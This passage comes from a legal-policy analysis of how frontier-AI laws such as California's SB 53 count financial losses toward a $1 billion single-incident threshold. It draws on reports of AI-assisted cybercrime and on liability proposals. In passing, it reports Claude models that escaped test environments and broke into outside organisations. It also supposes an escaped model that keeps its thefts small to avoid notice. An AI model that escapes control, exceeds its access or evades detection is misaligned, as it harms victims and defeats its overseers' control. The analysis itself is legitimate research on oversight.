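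The next table applies the rules from other fields to the campaign by analogy, using their ways of linking losses but not their thresholds. It assumes the intrusions are spread evenly over the 240 days.

| Rule | What links the losses | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law, in a government prosecution | A related course of conduct | $1.1 billion, or $1.2 billion if the groups' conduct is related |
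| California's test for adding up thefts | One intention, impulse and plan | $1.1 billion |
| SEC disclosure rule | Related intrusions at one company | About $60,000 |
| EU rules on recurring incidents | One company, one root cause, six months | About $60,000 |
| 72-hour clause | Losses that begin within three days | $15 million |
| London "event" test | Unity of time, place, cause and purpose | One coordinated attack |
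| "One source or original cause" | The group's decision, or the developer's weak safeguards | $1.1 billion or $1.2 billion |

The SEC's and the EU's rules add up small losses only within a single company, so neither would total the small losses that one flaw causes across many companies. Applying the EU's root-cause test across companies would give the total loss from each flaw, minus any losses outside the test's six-month window.

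### What "single incident" most likely means

Counting every intrusion as a separate incident reads the AI laws too narrowly. They refer to damage "arising from" an incident, so one incident can cause many losses, as one event can in the reinsurance cases. Someone who releases a worm such as NotPetya sets off one incident, even if the worm damages thousands of networks.

Counting by model is too broad. If everything one model did were a single incident, the words "arising from a single incident" would exclude almost nothing, and courts try to give every word an effect. Counting by flaw is more plausible for attacks, but a flaw is a condition that makes intrusions possible. In Mustill's terms, that makes it a cause, like the port's failure to guard the machines, whereas an incident seems closer to an event.

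The California diesel decision is the strongest support for counting related losses as a group. "Any one occurrence" is about as restrictive as "a single incident", and the court refused to use a dictionary definition to limit an occurrence to one incident. The Attorney General could add that California courts must read SB 53 liberally. The SEC's definition of "incident" also supports this reading because it includes a series of related intrusions.

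But Croskey relied on what an insurance customer would reasonably expect, and a developer isn't buying insurance. The SEC had to mention a series expressly, and its definition doesn't include the word "single". The hacking law and California's theft law also expressly provide for adding separate acts together, and legislators could have borrowed any of this wording.

The wording therefore best supports treating each coordinated attack as one incident. All the losses from one launch of the model would count together, however many companies it hit, but a new attack weeks later would be a new incident even if the same group was responsible. On this reading, the invented campaign almost certainly falls short of $1 billion because the intrusions are spread over eight months. It would pass that amount only if more than 16,600 of them came from one launch. It is unclear how this reading would apply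 if a group set the model running once and left it to find new victims for months. The group would have made a single decision, but the later intrusions would lack unity of time and place.

The reporting rules slightly support this reading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text of SB 53 required an incident report to include "the date of the critical safety incident", and the enacted law kept this item. A single date fits one attack better than an eight-month campaign. But the July text also counted schemes, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict between a scheme and a single date.

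The result could change if the model had escaped. The laws list escape separately among the kinds of model conduct that count. If a model escaped once and then carried out all 20,000 intrusions, a state could argue that the escape was the single incident and that the whole $1.2 billion arose from it. The developer might reply that each later intrusion was a separate incident. The state's argument is much stronger here than in the criminal campaign, because an escape, unlike a criminal plan, happens at a particular time and place.

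### What a court could draw from the deleted words

Legislators cut the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 before passing it, and this deletion matters most to the argument for counting by group. A California court could otherwise follow the diesel case and treat a scheme as one incident, but doing so now would restore a word that legislators removed.

California courts have long treated such a removal as evidence. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), the Court of Appeal found the legislature's rejection of a specific provision highly persuasive, and declined to read the law as if the provision were still there. The July list also suggests that the drafters did not think "incident" already included a scheme, since they mentioned schemes separately. SB 1047's earlier reference to "multiple related incidents" supports the same reading, although it was in a different bill.

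The Attorney General could answer that legislators may have thought the words redundant, although the industry coalition had complained that they widened the bill. A court might also decline to consult the drafts, because California judges start with the text and usually turn to its history only if the text is ambiguous. But the act doesn't define "incident", so judges would probably find the text ambiguous enough to consult them.

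The deletion supports only the conclusion that a shared scheme isn't enough by itself to make many attacks one incident. It doesn't imply that an attack with many victims is many incidents, because that attack could have counted as a "single incident" even in the July text. It also doesn't settle how long one attack can last. The deletion therefore doesn't give a court enough reason to count each of the 20,000 intrusions separately.

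The evidence is weaker still in New York and Illinois, whose legislators never removed the phrase themselves. Either state would find it easier to argue that one group's campaign is a single incident. New York could also cite the World Trade Center litigation, in which the federal appeals court found that "occurrence", when left undefined, had no uniform meaning under the state's law.

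## What reports of AI-enabled crime show, and how losses are traced to a model

However a court counts incidents, somebody has to show that a frontier model contributed to the losses. The public evidence comes mainly from AI developers and police. Developers can see how criminals use their models but rarely know how much the victims lost. Police collect complaints from victims, who rarely know which model the criminals used.

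### What developers have seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described misuse of Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases with the most victims involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into an online software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. At another software company, an attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations.

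Anthropic counts the organisations and records affected in these cases, not the money lost. If the attacker had reached 4,000 organisations, the average loss would have had to be $250,000 for the total to reach $1 billion. Much of the harm also came from the copying of data, which may not count as a loss of property.

Anthropic does give a sum for a Russian-speaking criminal operation it calls GTG-50020. The attackers stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, by extortion or by selling the data. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid.

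Anthropic can see how people used its models, so these accounts are good evidence that the attackers used Claude. They are weaker evidence of how common such crime is, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) takes many of the victim counts from Anthropic, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

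Identifying the model is much easier when the developer was running it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. According to the business news site CFO Dive, it found that three Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Nobody had to work out which customer or model was responsible. But Anthropic found the break-ins only by reviewing its records, and its disclosure covered access to systems rather than money lost.

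Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3%, used AI for tasks such as writing malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how much cybercrime involves AI. If someone writes malware with Claude and later runs it from their own computer, Anthropic may have no record of the attack.

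In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which the attackers used Claude to carry out attacks with little supervision. Losses from espionage are hard to measure in dollars because spies don't usually demand money and the value of a stolen secret is seldom recorded in anyone's accounts.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described criminals who used Claude Code, a programming tool, to steal data and extort its owners. They targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Claude analysed the stolen financial data to work out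 how much to demand.

The news aggregator Particle News reports demands of more than $500,000. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold. But a victim's loss can be lower or higher than the demand. A victim that refuses to pay loses no ransom, but investigating the theft and repairing its systems may cost more than the criminals demanded.

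The August report also covers fraud. In one case, a seller used Claude to build a chatbot for romance scams and offered it to other criminals. Anthropic could see the seller's account, but the buyers and their victims might never have used Claude directly. In another, North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. Their employers received some work for the salaries they paid, so it is unclear how much of the pay counts as a loss.

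| Evidence | Victims | Money demanded | Money lost | How AI use was established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 report | About 200 organisations in one case, thousands in another | No total given | No total given | Developer's records |
| GTG-50020, 2026 report | One organisation in the case with a known demand | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | No figure given | Developer's records |
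| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | About 30 targets | Not applicable | No figure given | Developer's records |
| Extortion campaign, August 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Some demands above $500,000 | No figure given | Developer's records |
| FBI complaints, 2025 | 22,364 complaints | Not counted | $893 million | References to AI in complaints |

### Complaints that mention AI

Only the last row of the table has a figure for money lost. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, included a section on AI for the first time in its annual report on 2025 data. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses.

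The FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Such references are much weaker evidence than a developer's records, because most victims can only guess how a criminal wrote a message or produced a voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes $632 million of the investment fraud losses as "confirmed" to be AI-assisted, but a complaint that mentions AI doesn't confirm that the criminal used it.

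SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI thinks the true figure could be higher. Many victims probably never suspect that AI was involved. But the count could also include frauds in which the criminals didn't use AI. Someone who loses money to a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI in the complaint even if people wrote every message. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but the figure isn't strictly a minimum.

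The average loss in these complaints was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses, and it costs victims far more than most other online crimes, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubled what criminals could take. Measuring AI's effect fairly would require comparing similar frauds with and without AI.

The complaints behind IC3's $893 million total must involve many unconnected criminals and probably several models. Even if one group had used one model for every fraud counted, the total would pass SB 1047's $500 million threshold but fall short of the $1 billion one. IC3 doesn't break down the losses by model, so no developer could use the total to calculate its own share.

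Forecasts of AI fraud are even less reliable. If a consultancy started with the $893 million that victims reported and assumed that losses would double every year, it would forecast $7.1 billion for 2028. The assumed growth rate would account for $6.2 billion of that, and a lower rate could remove most of it.

### Connecting a loss to an attack

To trace a loss to a model, investigators have to connect the loss to an attack, show that the attackers used AI, and identify the model they used. Each step can fail even if the others succeed.

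A firm whose files suddenly become unreadable knows it has been attacked, but stolen data can cause losses at other companies. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers copied millions of payment card records from a technology provider. If other criminals buy the card numbers, the losses fall on banks and shops, perhaps months later. A bank can't be sure which theft led to its loss, because several thieves may have stolen the same card number from different companies.

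### Showing that the attackers used AI

AI-assisted attacks can also be difficult to distinguish from other attacks. A stolen password works equally well whether a person or a model enters it. Anthropic notes that the attackers in its September cases relied on familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched flaws.

The speed of an attack can be a clue that AI was involved. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But a skilled person with ordinary automated tools can also work fast, so speed alone isn't proof.

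NTIA, a U.S. Commerce Department agency, observes that people harmed by AI systems may struggle to prove AI's role or even to recognise it. Its examples are employment and financial discrimination, where victims usually know which company made the decision, whereas victims of cybercrime often don't know who attacked them.

### Identifying the model

Even if investigators find clear evidence of AI on an attacker's computer, they have to establish which model the attacker used. The developer's records may also lead them to the wrong person, because criminals steal API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill a customer's account. In the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests would have appeared to come from the key's owner.

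An attacker can also be wrong about which model they used. Anthropic describes criminals who claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to another company's model. A buyer who later told the police that Claude had helped with a fraud could be honestly mistaken.

Some attackers use several models. Anthropic describes a campaign against European political organisations in which the attacker had AI agents check findings from different models. If one developer's model finds a flaw and another's writes the code to exploit it, each developer sees only part of the attack. Investigators would also need to check whether the model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. Anthropic reports that the misuse in its cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but these family names don't establish how much computing power was used to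 train a particular model.

Losses are hardest to trace to a model when its weights are openly released. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on a private computer, so the developer receives no record of what people do with it. SB 53 covers a developer that releases a frontier model this way, because it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. But that developer would probably learn of misuse only from the police, a victim or the news.

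| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Their own losses and traces on their own systems | The model used and other victims' losses |
| Developer of a model that runs on its own servers | Requests, answers and account details | What the victims lost and what attackers did without the model |
| Police and private investigators | Evidence from several victims, and sometimes an attacker's computer | Complete losses, and the developer's records unless it provides them |
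| Developer of an openly released model | Reports from other people | How most users run the model |

These gaps compound, so investigators may trace only part of a campaign's losses to a model. Suppose a campaign causes $1.2 billion in losses. Investigators connect 90% of the losses to the campaign, find evidence of AI use behind 70% of those, and identify the model behind 80% of the AI-linked losses. They have then traced about $605 million to the model, roughly half the total. At those rates, a campaign would have to cause almost $2 billion in losses before they could trace $1 billion to one model.

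### What "materially contribute" requires

Once investigators identify the model, they have to decide whether it materially contributed to the loss. The state laws don't define "materially contribute", but in ordinary legal usage the contribution has to be more than trivial.

California negligence law has a similar test, which asks whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct usually fails that test if the same harm would have happened without it. A developer could cite this rule when criminals already had the skills and tools for an attack. The state could answer that the AI laws refer to contributing to harm, and that they use the test for disclosure, not compensation.

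The text that AGORA reproduces excludes harm "in combination with other software", but this exclusion seems to add little because the main definition already requires a material contribution. In practice, it probably stops people from assuming that a model contributed just because it was running alongside the software that failed.

Suppose criminals use ordinary scanning software to find vulnerable companies and a frontier model to translate their ransom notes. The scanner and the malware cause nearly all the damage, so the exclusion should apply. If the model instead finds an unknown flaw, writes code to exploit it and breaks into the companies, its contribution is material even though the attack also needs the flawed software. The case is harder if the model fixes errors in malware that the criminals had mostly finished. Its contribution might be material if they would otherwise have given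 up, but not if they could have fixed the errors themselves within a day.

New York's clause on blaming "another person, entity, or factor" is in the violations section of the New York State Senate text, so it would matter most if the Attorney General sued a developer for failing to report an incident.

The clause lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible, but that argument isn't a complete defence. In almost every crime involving AI, some person started the model or left a system poorly protected. If blaming that person were enough to avoid liability, the law's references to cyberattacks and theft would cover very little. A loss can have several material contributors, so a criminal's responsibility doesn't remove the model's contribution.

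### Sixty victims or a hundred

Suppose a gang would have hit 60 companies without a model but hits 100 with one. Each company loses $12 million in property, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the losses all come from one coordinated attack and the model acts without meaningful human oversight, the only question is how much of the loss to count.

| Approach | Loss counted | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
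| Count every loss to which the model materially contributed | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Count only the increase in losses | $480 million | No |
| Count a victim only if the model probably made the difference | $0 | No |

The case for counting all of the damage is that the laws require a material contribution to more than $1 billion of damage, whether or not the model's own share exceeds that amount. If the model broke into all 100 companies, it contributed to every loss, even though the gang could have reached some of the companies another way.

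Counting 40% measures what the model changed. SaferAI's risk models forecast losses in the same way. Anthropic also tries to measure this uplift, but by the speed, scale and depth of an attack rather than in money. An investigator who knows that a break-in took three hours instead of three days can't work out from that how many of the 100 victims would have escaped without the model.

The argument for counting nothing depends on judging each victim separately. If the gang would have hit 60 of the same 100 companies anyway, and nobody knows which 60, each company had a 60% chance of being hit without the model, so it is more likely than not that the model made no difference to that company. A court that applied this test to each company would count none of the losses, even though the model caused $480 million of them.

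The same test can also overcount losses. If the gang would have hit only 40 companies without the model, the model probably made the difference for each victim, and the court would count the full $1.2 billion. No one can observe how many companies the gang would have hit without the model, yet a change in that number from 51 to 49 would raise the total from zero to $1.2 billion.

If the gang used the model in every attack, the wording best supports counting the whole loss, because it doesn't divide losses into shares and a model can contribute to a loss without being necessary for it. But if the gang hit 60 companies by its usual methods and used the model only for the other 40, the model contributed to $480 million of the damage.

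The 40% approach would make the threshold much harder to reach. The model would have to account for at least 84 of the 100 victims, so the gang could have hit no more than 16 without it. The result also depends on what the gang is assumed to use in the model's place. If it could have switched to a freely downloadable model and hit 90 companies, the first model added only ten victims and $120 million. A developer could therefore make its model's contribution look small by pointing out that competitors' models were nearly as good.

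A developer that forecasts only the increase in losses could therefore conclude that its model poses no billion-dollar risk, and later find that the whole loss counts toward the threshold. The laws use the same definition for forecasting losses and for counting them afterward, so the developer should use the same approach for both, or at least disclose which one it used in its forecast.

### Why a developer may not know the total

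This makes it hard for a developer to tell when separate cases of misuse have together passed $1 billion. If the people behind the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned had caused an average of $1.2 million in damage per account, the total would have been about $1 billion. Anthropic might not be able to name all the victims, let alone add up their losses.

Whether those cases form one incident is a legal question, but to assess it the developer would have to know which accounts belonged to the same group, which attacks had worked, and what each victim had lost. One group can use dozens of accounts, and several groups can share one stolen key. If a group divides its work between two developers' models, each developer may see attacks that caused $600 million of damage and conclude that the campaign is below the threshold, although the total is $1.2 billion.

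SB 53's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A large developer's published framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't prescribe a way to estimate victims' losses. So a developer that investigates thoroughly may have to report, while one that investigates less may never learn enough to start the reporting period. New York's reasonable-belief test slightly reduces the advantage of investigating less, because a developer can't wait for certainty once it has learned enough facts.

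California and New York must both give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so state officials could in principle compare victims' losses with a developer's account of the attack. But most victims won't know that a frontier model was involved, and developers have no duty to report the smaller cases whose losses officials would need to add together.

### Proposals to change liability

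Several proposals would make developers pay for some of the harm their systems cause. None of those described below was law when announced, and most wouldn't change the dollar threshold. They could still reveal evidence that stays with developers and victims under the disclosure laws.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. According to the heading of her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the draft aims to hold developers accountable for harms caused by their agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a user. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A company attacked by a rogue agent is a third party because it has no contract with the developer.

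A firm could sue over a $300,000 loss, far below the $1 billion threshold, and a court could order the developer to hand over relevant records. If enough firms sued, their claims could reveal a pattern that no single victim could see. But a victim would first need some reason to suspect a particular developer, so easier lawsuits would help most when somebody has already identified the model.

The CLAIM Act's focus on agents may also limit its effect on fraud. The Act fits cases where an agent breaks into a company by itself better than cases where a criminal asks a model for advice, or uses it to write a thousand messages, and then carries out the fraud personally.

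The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on "catastrophic" AI risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that such liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

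An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child. The comparison fits cybercrime less well, because a model that writes working malware for a criminal has done what its user wanted. The victim would have to show that the model was defective because it lacked better safeguards.

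The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model product-liability bill that would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with each party's share based on its actual contribution. That means a victim could usually collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which could then seek repayment from the others. In the example of the 100 companies, the victims wouldn't have to wait for a developer and a deployer to settle their shares of the $1.2 billion.

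A second model bill goes further and would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, so victims wouldn't have to prove a defect (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The full text, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), justifies this partly on the ground that such harm can be too large for victims or deployers to absorb or insure. But the harm must still be "caused by" the model, so a victim would have to identify the model and prove its role.

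The main argument for new liability is that victims can rarely recover anything from criminals they can't find. In a statement to U.S. senators, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. Opponents argue that developers shouldn't be liable for other people's crimes. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

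That concern is strongest when a developer took reasonable precautions and a criminal got around them. It is weaker when an agent attacks someone whom its user never intended to harm, because there may be no criminal to blame. For openly released models, though, the developer never had usage records, and no liability rule can change that. The evidence would have to come from the attacker's computer, if the police find it.

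## The case for and against counting one incident at a time

California's legislators never recorded why they narrowed SB 53 to a single incident, so the arguments for that choice come from other sources. Many date from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, when critics feared that small harms from ordinary use would be added together to reach the bill's $500 million threshold. Direct criticism of the single-incident test is rarer, and the clearest example concerns deaths rather than financial losses.

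Under the most likely reading of the test, losses from one coordinated attack count together, but losses from separate attacks don't, even if one group is responsible for all of them. The arguments below are based on that reading.

### Keeping the law to catastrophes

One reason for the single-incident test is to keep ordinary crime out of a law about catastrophes. Supporters of SB 1047 stressed on a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the bill "only addresses extreme risks". *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for its limited scope. It warns that the quarterly summaries, which developers must file even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks". The article doesn't discuss the single-incident test, but reports of everyday fraud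 would add far more paperwork.

A sudden loss also needs a faster response than a gradual one. If an attack on payroll software hits 4,000 firms in a day, officials may have only hours to warn other firms and make sure workers are paid. Banks and police have more time to adapt to fraud spread over a year. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better suited to sudden losses.

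Khan discusses a similar choice in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which limits "safety" to the most severe risks. She considers this defensible, because those risks could be catastrophic, but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers to government. The proposal leaves fraud to other rules that it doesn't identify.

The state laws would also stay narrow without the single-incident test. The loss would still have to exceed $1 billion and come from one of the listed kinds of conduct, which for most cybercrime means a model acting without human oversight. Very few criminal groups steal that much by any method. The argument against adding up losses is therefore weak when one group carries out all the attacks, though it is stronger when the criminals are unrelated.

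### The email-writing model

Without a limit on adding losses together, any widely used model might eventually pass the threshold. Quintin Pope, a critic of SB 1047, made this argument in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) quotes in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. Pope imagined a harmless model that writes emails, and fraudsters who attach malware to them. The FBI had recorded about $12.5 billion of losses from online crime in 2023. If 5% of criminals used the model and caused 5% of the losses, it would be involved in $625 million of damage, even if those criminals would have stolen just as much without it. Five percent of the losses in the FBI's 2025 figures is $1.04 billion, which is above the threshold in the current laws.

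The forum post *What prevents SB-1047 from triggering on deep fake porn/voice cloning fraud?* raised a similar worry, asking whether a jury could value the harm from deepfakes of thousands of children at $500 million.

Mowshowitz replied that SB 1047 didn't count damage this way. One of its money tests covered only critical infrastructure and the other covered only crimes that a model committed autonomously, so a million email scams costing $500 each would meet neither. To reassure critics, he still suggested requiring harm under the bill's catch-all to be "acute and concentrated", which would have worked much like the single-incident test.

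Pope's example is a good argument against counting every loss in which a model played some part. But the problem there is that the model made no difference to the losses, and the enacted laws already require the model to have contributed materially. Even if a law added up every fraud in the country, an email-writing tool would usually not meet that requirement or the one on human oversight.

Popularity would still distort a total for each model. A model with 500 million users would pass $1 billion if its unsupervised frauds cost $3 per user a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. A model with 5 million users would not pass it even if its frauds cost $60 per user, 20 times as much, because the total would be only $300 million. The $1.5 billion is a real loss, but it reflects how many people use the model more than how dangerous the model is.

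### What a developer can recognise

A developer can recognise one very large attack, because factories stop and journalists write about it, but can't easily add up the losses of thousands of separate victims, many of whom never tell anyone.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar argument in a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

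But the single-incident test still requires adding up losses, since even the payroll attack has thousands of victims. A developer's records can also connect accounts used against victims who don't know of each other. The records rarely show what each victim lost, so it is better to measure a campaign by something the developer can see, such as the number of accounts or victims, than to ignore it. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, so the first report doesn't need a final total.

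### Fraud and hacking are already crimes

The expert group that advised California's governor recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning the risk AI adds beyond what older tools, such as search engines, already made possible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this idea to explain SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. One could argue from it that ordinary fraud should be left to police and banks, since prosecutors can already charge someone who steals from 60,000 people without needing an AI law.

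Existing criminal law already covers everything on the list of criminal conduct, including murder, extortion and a cyberattack on a car maker. If that were enough reason to leave out scattered fraud, it would also be enough reason to leave out a billion-dollar attack. The AI laws put duties on developers because developers know things about their models that the police don't. The marginal-risk principle isn't a reason to favour large incidents either. A model that adds $2 billion of small frauds adds more financial risk than one that adds a single attack costing $1.1 billion.

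### Harm to society depends on the total

The most direct criticism of the single-incident test comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of one model that threatens hundreds of deaths "through separate channels and at different times". An employee might be unable to report this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths might not come from a single incident. The same reasoning applies to money, since $1.2 billion stolen from 60,000 people is as large a loss as $1.2 billion stolen from one bank.

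Losses that add up to the same total don't always do the same harm, though. A sudden billion-dollar loss can bankrupt a firm or shut down a payment system, while an economy may absorb the same amount more easily in small pieces. Counting one incident at a time is therefore a reasonable guide to disruption, but it is a poor guide to hardship. A big company may have insurance, cash reserves and thousands of shareholders who each bear a little of the loss, while a retired couple who lose $20,000 may have none of these.

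### Cheaper attacks and split attacks

AI could also shift crime toward the small losses that the test leaves out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that frontier models can lower technical barriers for attackers and help them operate at scale. If deceiving one person takes $2,000 worth of a criminal's time, only people likely to lose more than that are worth targeting. If a model can do the same work for $20, defrauding people of $200 becomes profitable. Total losses could then rise while the average loss falls.

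Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. Complaints to the FBI that mention AI can't show whether it is, because most of the losses they report come from investment fraud. AI might also make enormous attacks more common by finding flaws in software that thousands of firms use, and the test would count those attacks.

Counting one incident at a time could also let attackers stay below the threshold by splitting their work, for example by stealing $3 billion in four attacks of $750 million each. They would gain little by doing this, because the AI laws put no duties on them. By contrast, people split bank deposits because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and those reports expose the depositor.

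Criminals have other reasons to split their work. Spreading it over many accounts and several developers' models makes it harder to detect. Doing so can also keep each attack below the threshold, even if the criminals have never heard of the law. If an escaped model took small sums to avoid attention, each theft could also fall below the threshold.

The developer has a more direct incentive to count attacks separately. Its staff are the first to judge whether 50 similar break-ins are one incident or 50, and counting them as 50 makes a report less likely. A rule that combined related attacks would reduce this incentive, although the developer would still judge which attacks were related.

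### Reporting that starts at $1 billion

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says incident reports should help the state deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". But on the plain reading of SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report a purely financial loss until it passes $1 billion.

If a fraud costs $10 million in its first month and that monthly cost keeps doubling, total losses pass $50 million in the third month and $1 billion in the seventh. By the end of the seventh month, the fraud has cost $1.27 billion, $1.2 billion of it after the third month. A report made when losses passed $50 million could therefore have helped prevent most of the damage.

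The Institute for Law & AI similarly criticizes the whistleblower rules, which don't specifically protect employees who warn that a critical safety incident might happen. It argues that protecting such warnings could have encouraged companies to prevent incidents instead of only reporting them.

A defender of the test could point to the state's other sources of early information, though these have limits. Large developers publish risk assessments for new models and send the state summaries about internal use of their models. These documents cover only catastrophic risk, so they can leave out scattered fraud for the same reason that incident reports do. Members of the public can also report incidents, but California's emergency office may choose not to review their reports.

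### Counting as catastrophic, or only being reported

The arguments about keeping the law narrow mainly concern whether scattered crime should count as catastrophic risk. The argument about early warning concerns a separate question, whether a developer should report that crime.

If scattered crime counted as catastrophic risk, large developers would have to cover it in their frameworks and publish summaries of any assessments before each major release. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, an outside assessor would also weigh the risk of such crime against the model's benefits. A duty to report would require much less, because the developer would only have to tell a state office what had happened. In California, these reports are exempt from the public records law, and the office publishes only anonymised summaries.

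For physical harm, the state laws already set a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for calling it a catastrophe. If a frontier model escapes control and injures one person, the developer must report it, but a catastrophe requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The laws have no similar lower threshold for financial losses. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had one for escaped models, but legislators removed it.

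Drafters can change the definition of a critical safety incident without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft of the Great American AI Act largely kept the states' definition of catastrophic risk but defined critical safety incidents more broadly in some respects and more narrowly in others. A legislator who doesn't consider scattered fraud a catastrophe could therefore still require developers to report it.

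### What other wordings would catch

The table applies six alternatives to the $1.2 billion year-long fraud, first with one group responsible and then with 500 unconnected criminals. The model acts without human oversight in both cases. The figures of 10,000 victims and $50 million are only examples.

| Wording | One group | 500 unconnected criminals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple related incidents" | Counts | Depends on whether using the same model makes the frauds related | Disputes about what "related" means |
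| "Scheme, or course of conduct" | Counts | Doesn't count | Somebody has to link the victims to one group |
| Yearly total for each model | Counts | Counts | Popular models pass more easily, and nobody has the full total |
| At least 10,000 victims | Counts | Counts if the law adds up victims for each model | Trivial losses can count |
| Capability trigger with no dollar figure | Covered before any loss | Covered before any loss | Hard to define for fraud |
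| Reporting tier at $50 million per scheme | Reportable | Not reportable, at $2.4 million each | More reports to write and read |

Legislators could make the wording on related incidents clearer by listing the links that make incidents related, such as the same attacker or the same software flaw. If they also listed the same AI model, the rule would add up all the losses linked to each model, which would bring in all the problems of Pope's example.

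Restoring the words "scheme or course of conduct" would be the smallest change, since California has already drafted them. They would work best when a developer's records connect the accounts behind a campaign, and worst when criminals share stolen access or use several models.

A yearly total depends on how the year is defined. If the fraud began in July and took $100 million a month for 12 months, it would cost $600 million in each of two calendar years and never pass $1 billion in either. Counting losses over any 12-month period would capture the full $1.2 billion.

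A higher threshold could keep a model from reaching it just because many people use the model. Mowshowitz thought many small incidents would need to cause "at least billions of dollars" of additional harm to be as severe as the other harms in SB 1047. To reach a $5 billion threshold, a model would have to be involved in about 24% of all the losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025.

If the total counts only the harm a model adds beyond what was possible without it, two developers with equally dangerous models can each argue that attackers could have used the other's model instead. Mowshowitz proposed comparing a model only with models known to be safe, which would rule out that argument.

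A threshold could instead be based on the number of victims, which developers can often count more easily than losses. At 5,000 victims a month, the year-long fraud would reach 10,000 victims after two months. But if each victim lost $5, their losses would total only $50,000. If the threshold counted only people who lost at least $1,000, 10,000 victims would mean at least $10 million in losses.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar count when deciding which models need stricter rules. It treats having at least 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a model has wide reach. Those users are the developer's own customers, who are much easier to find than victims.

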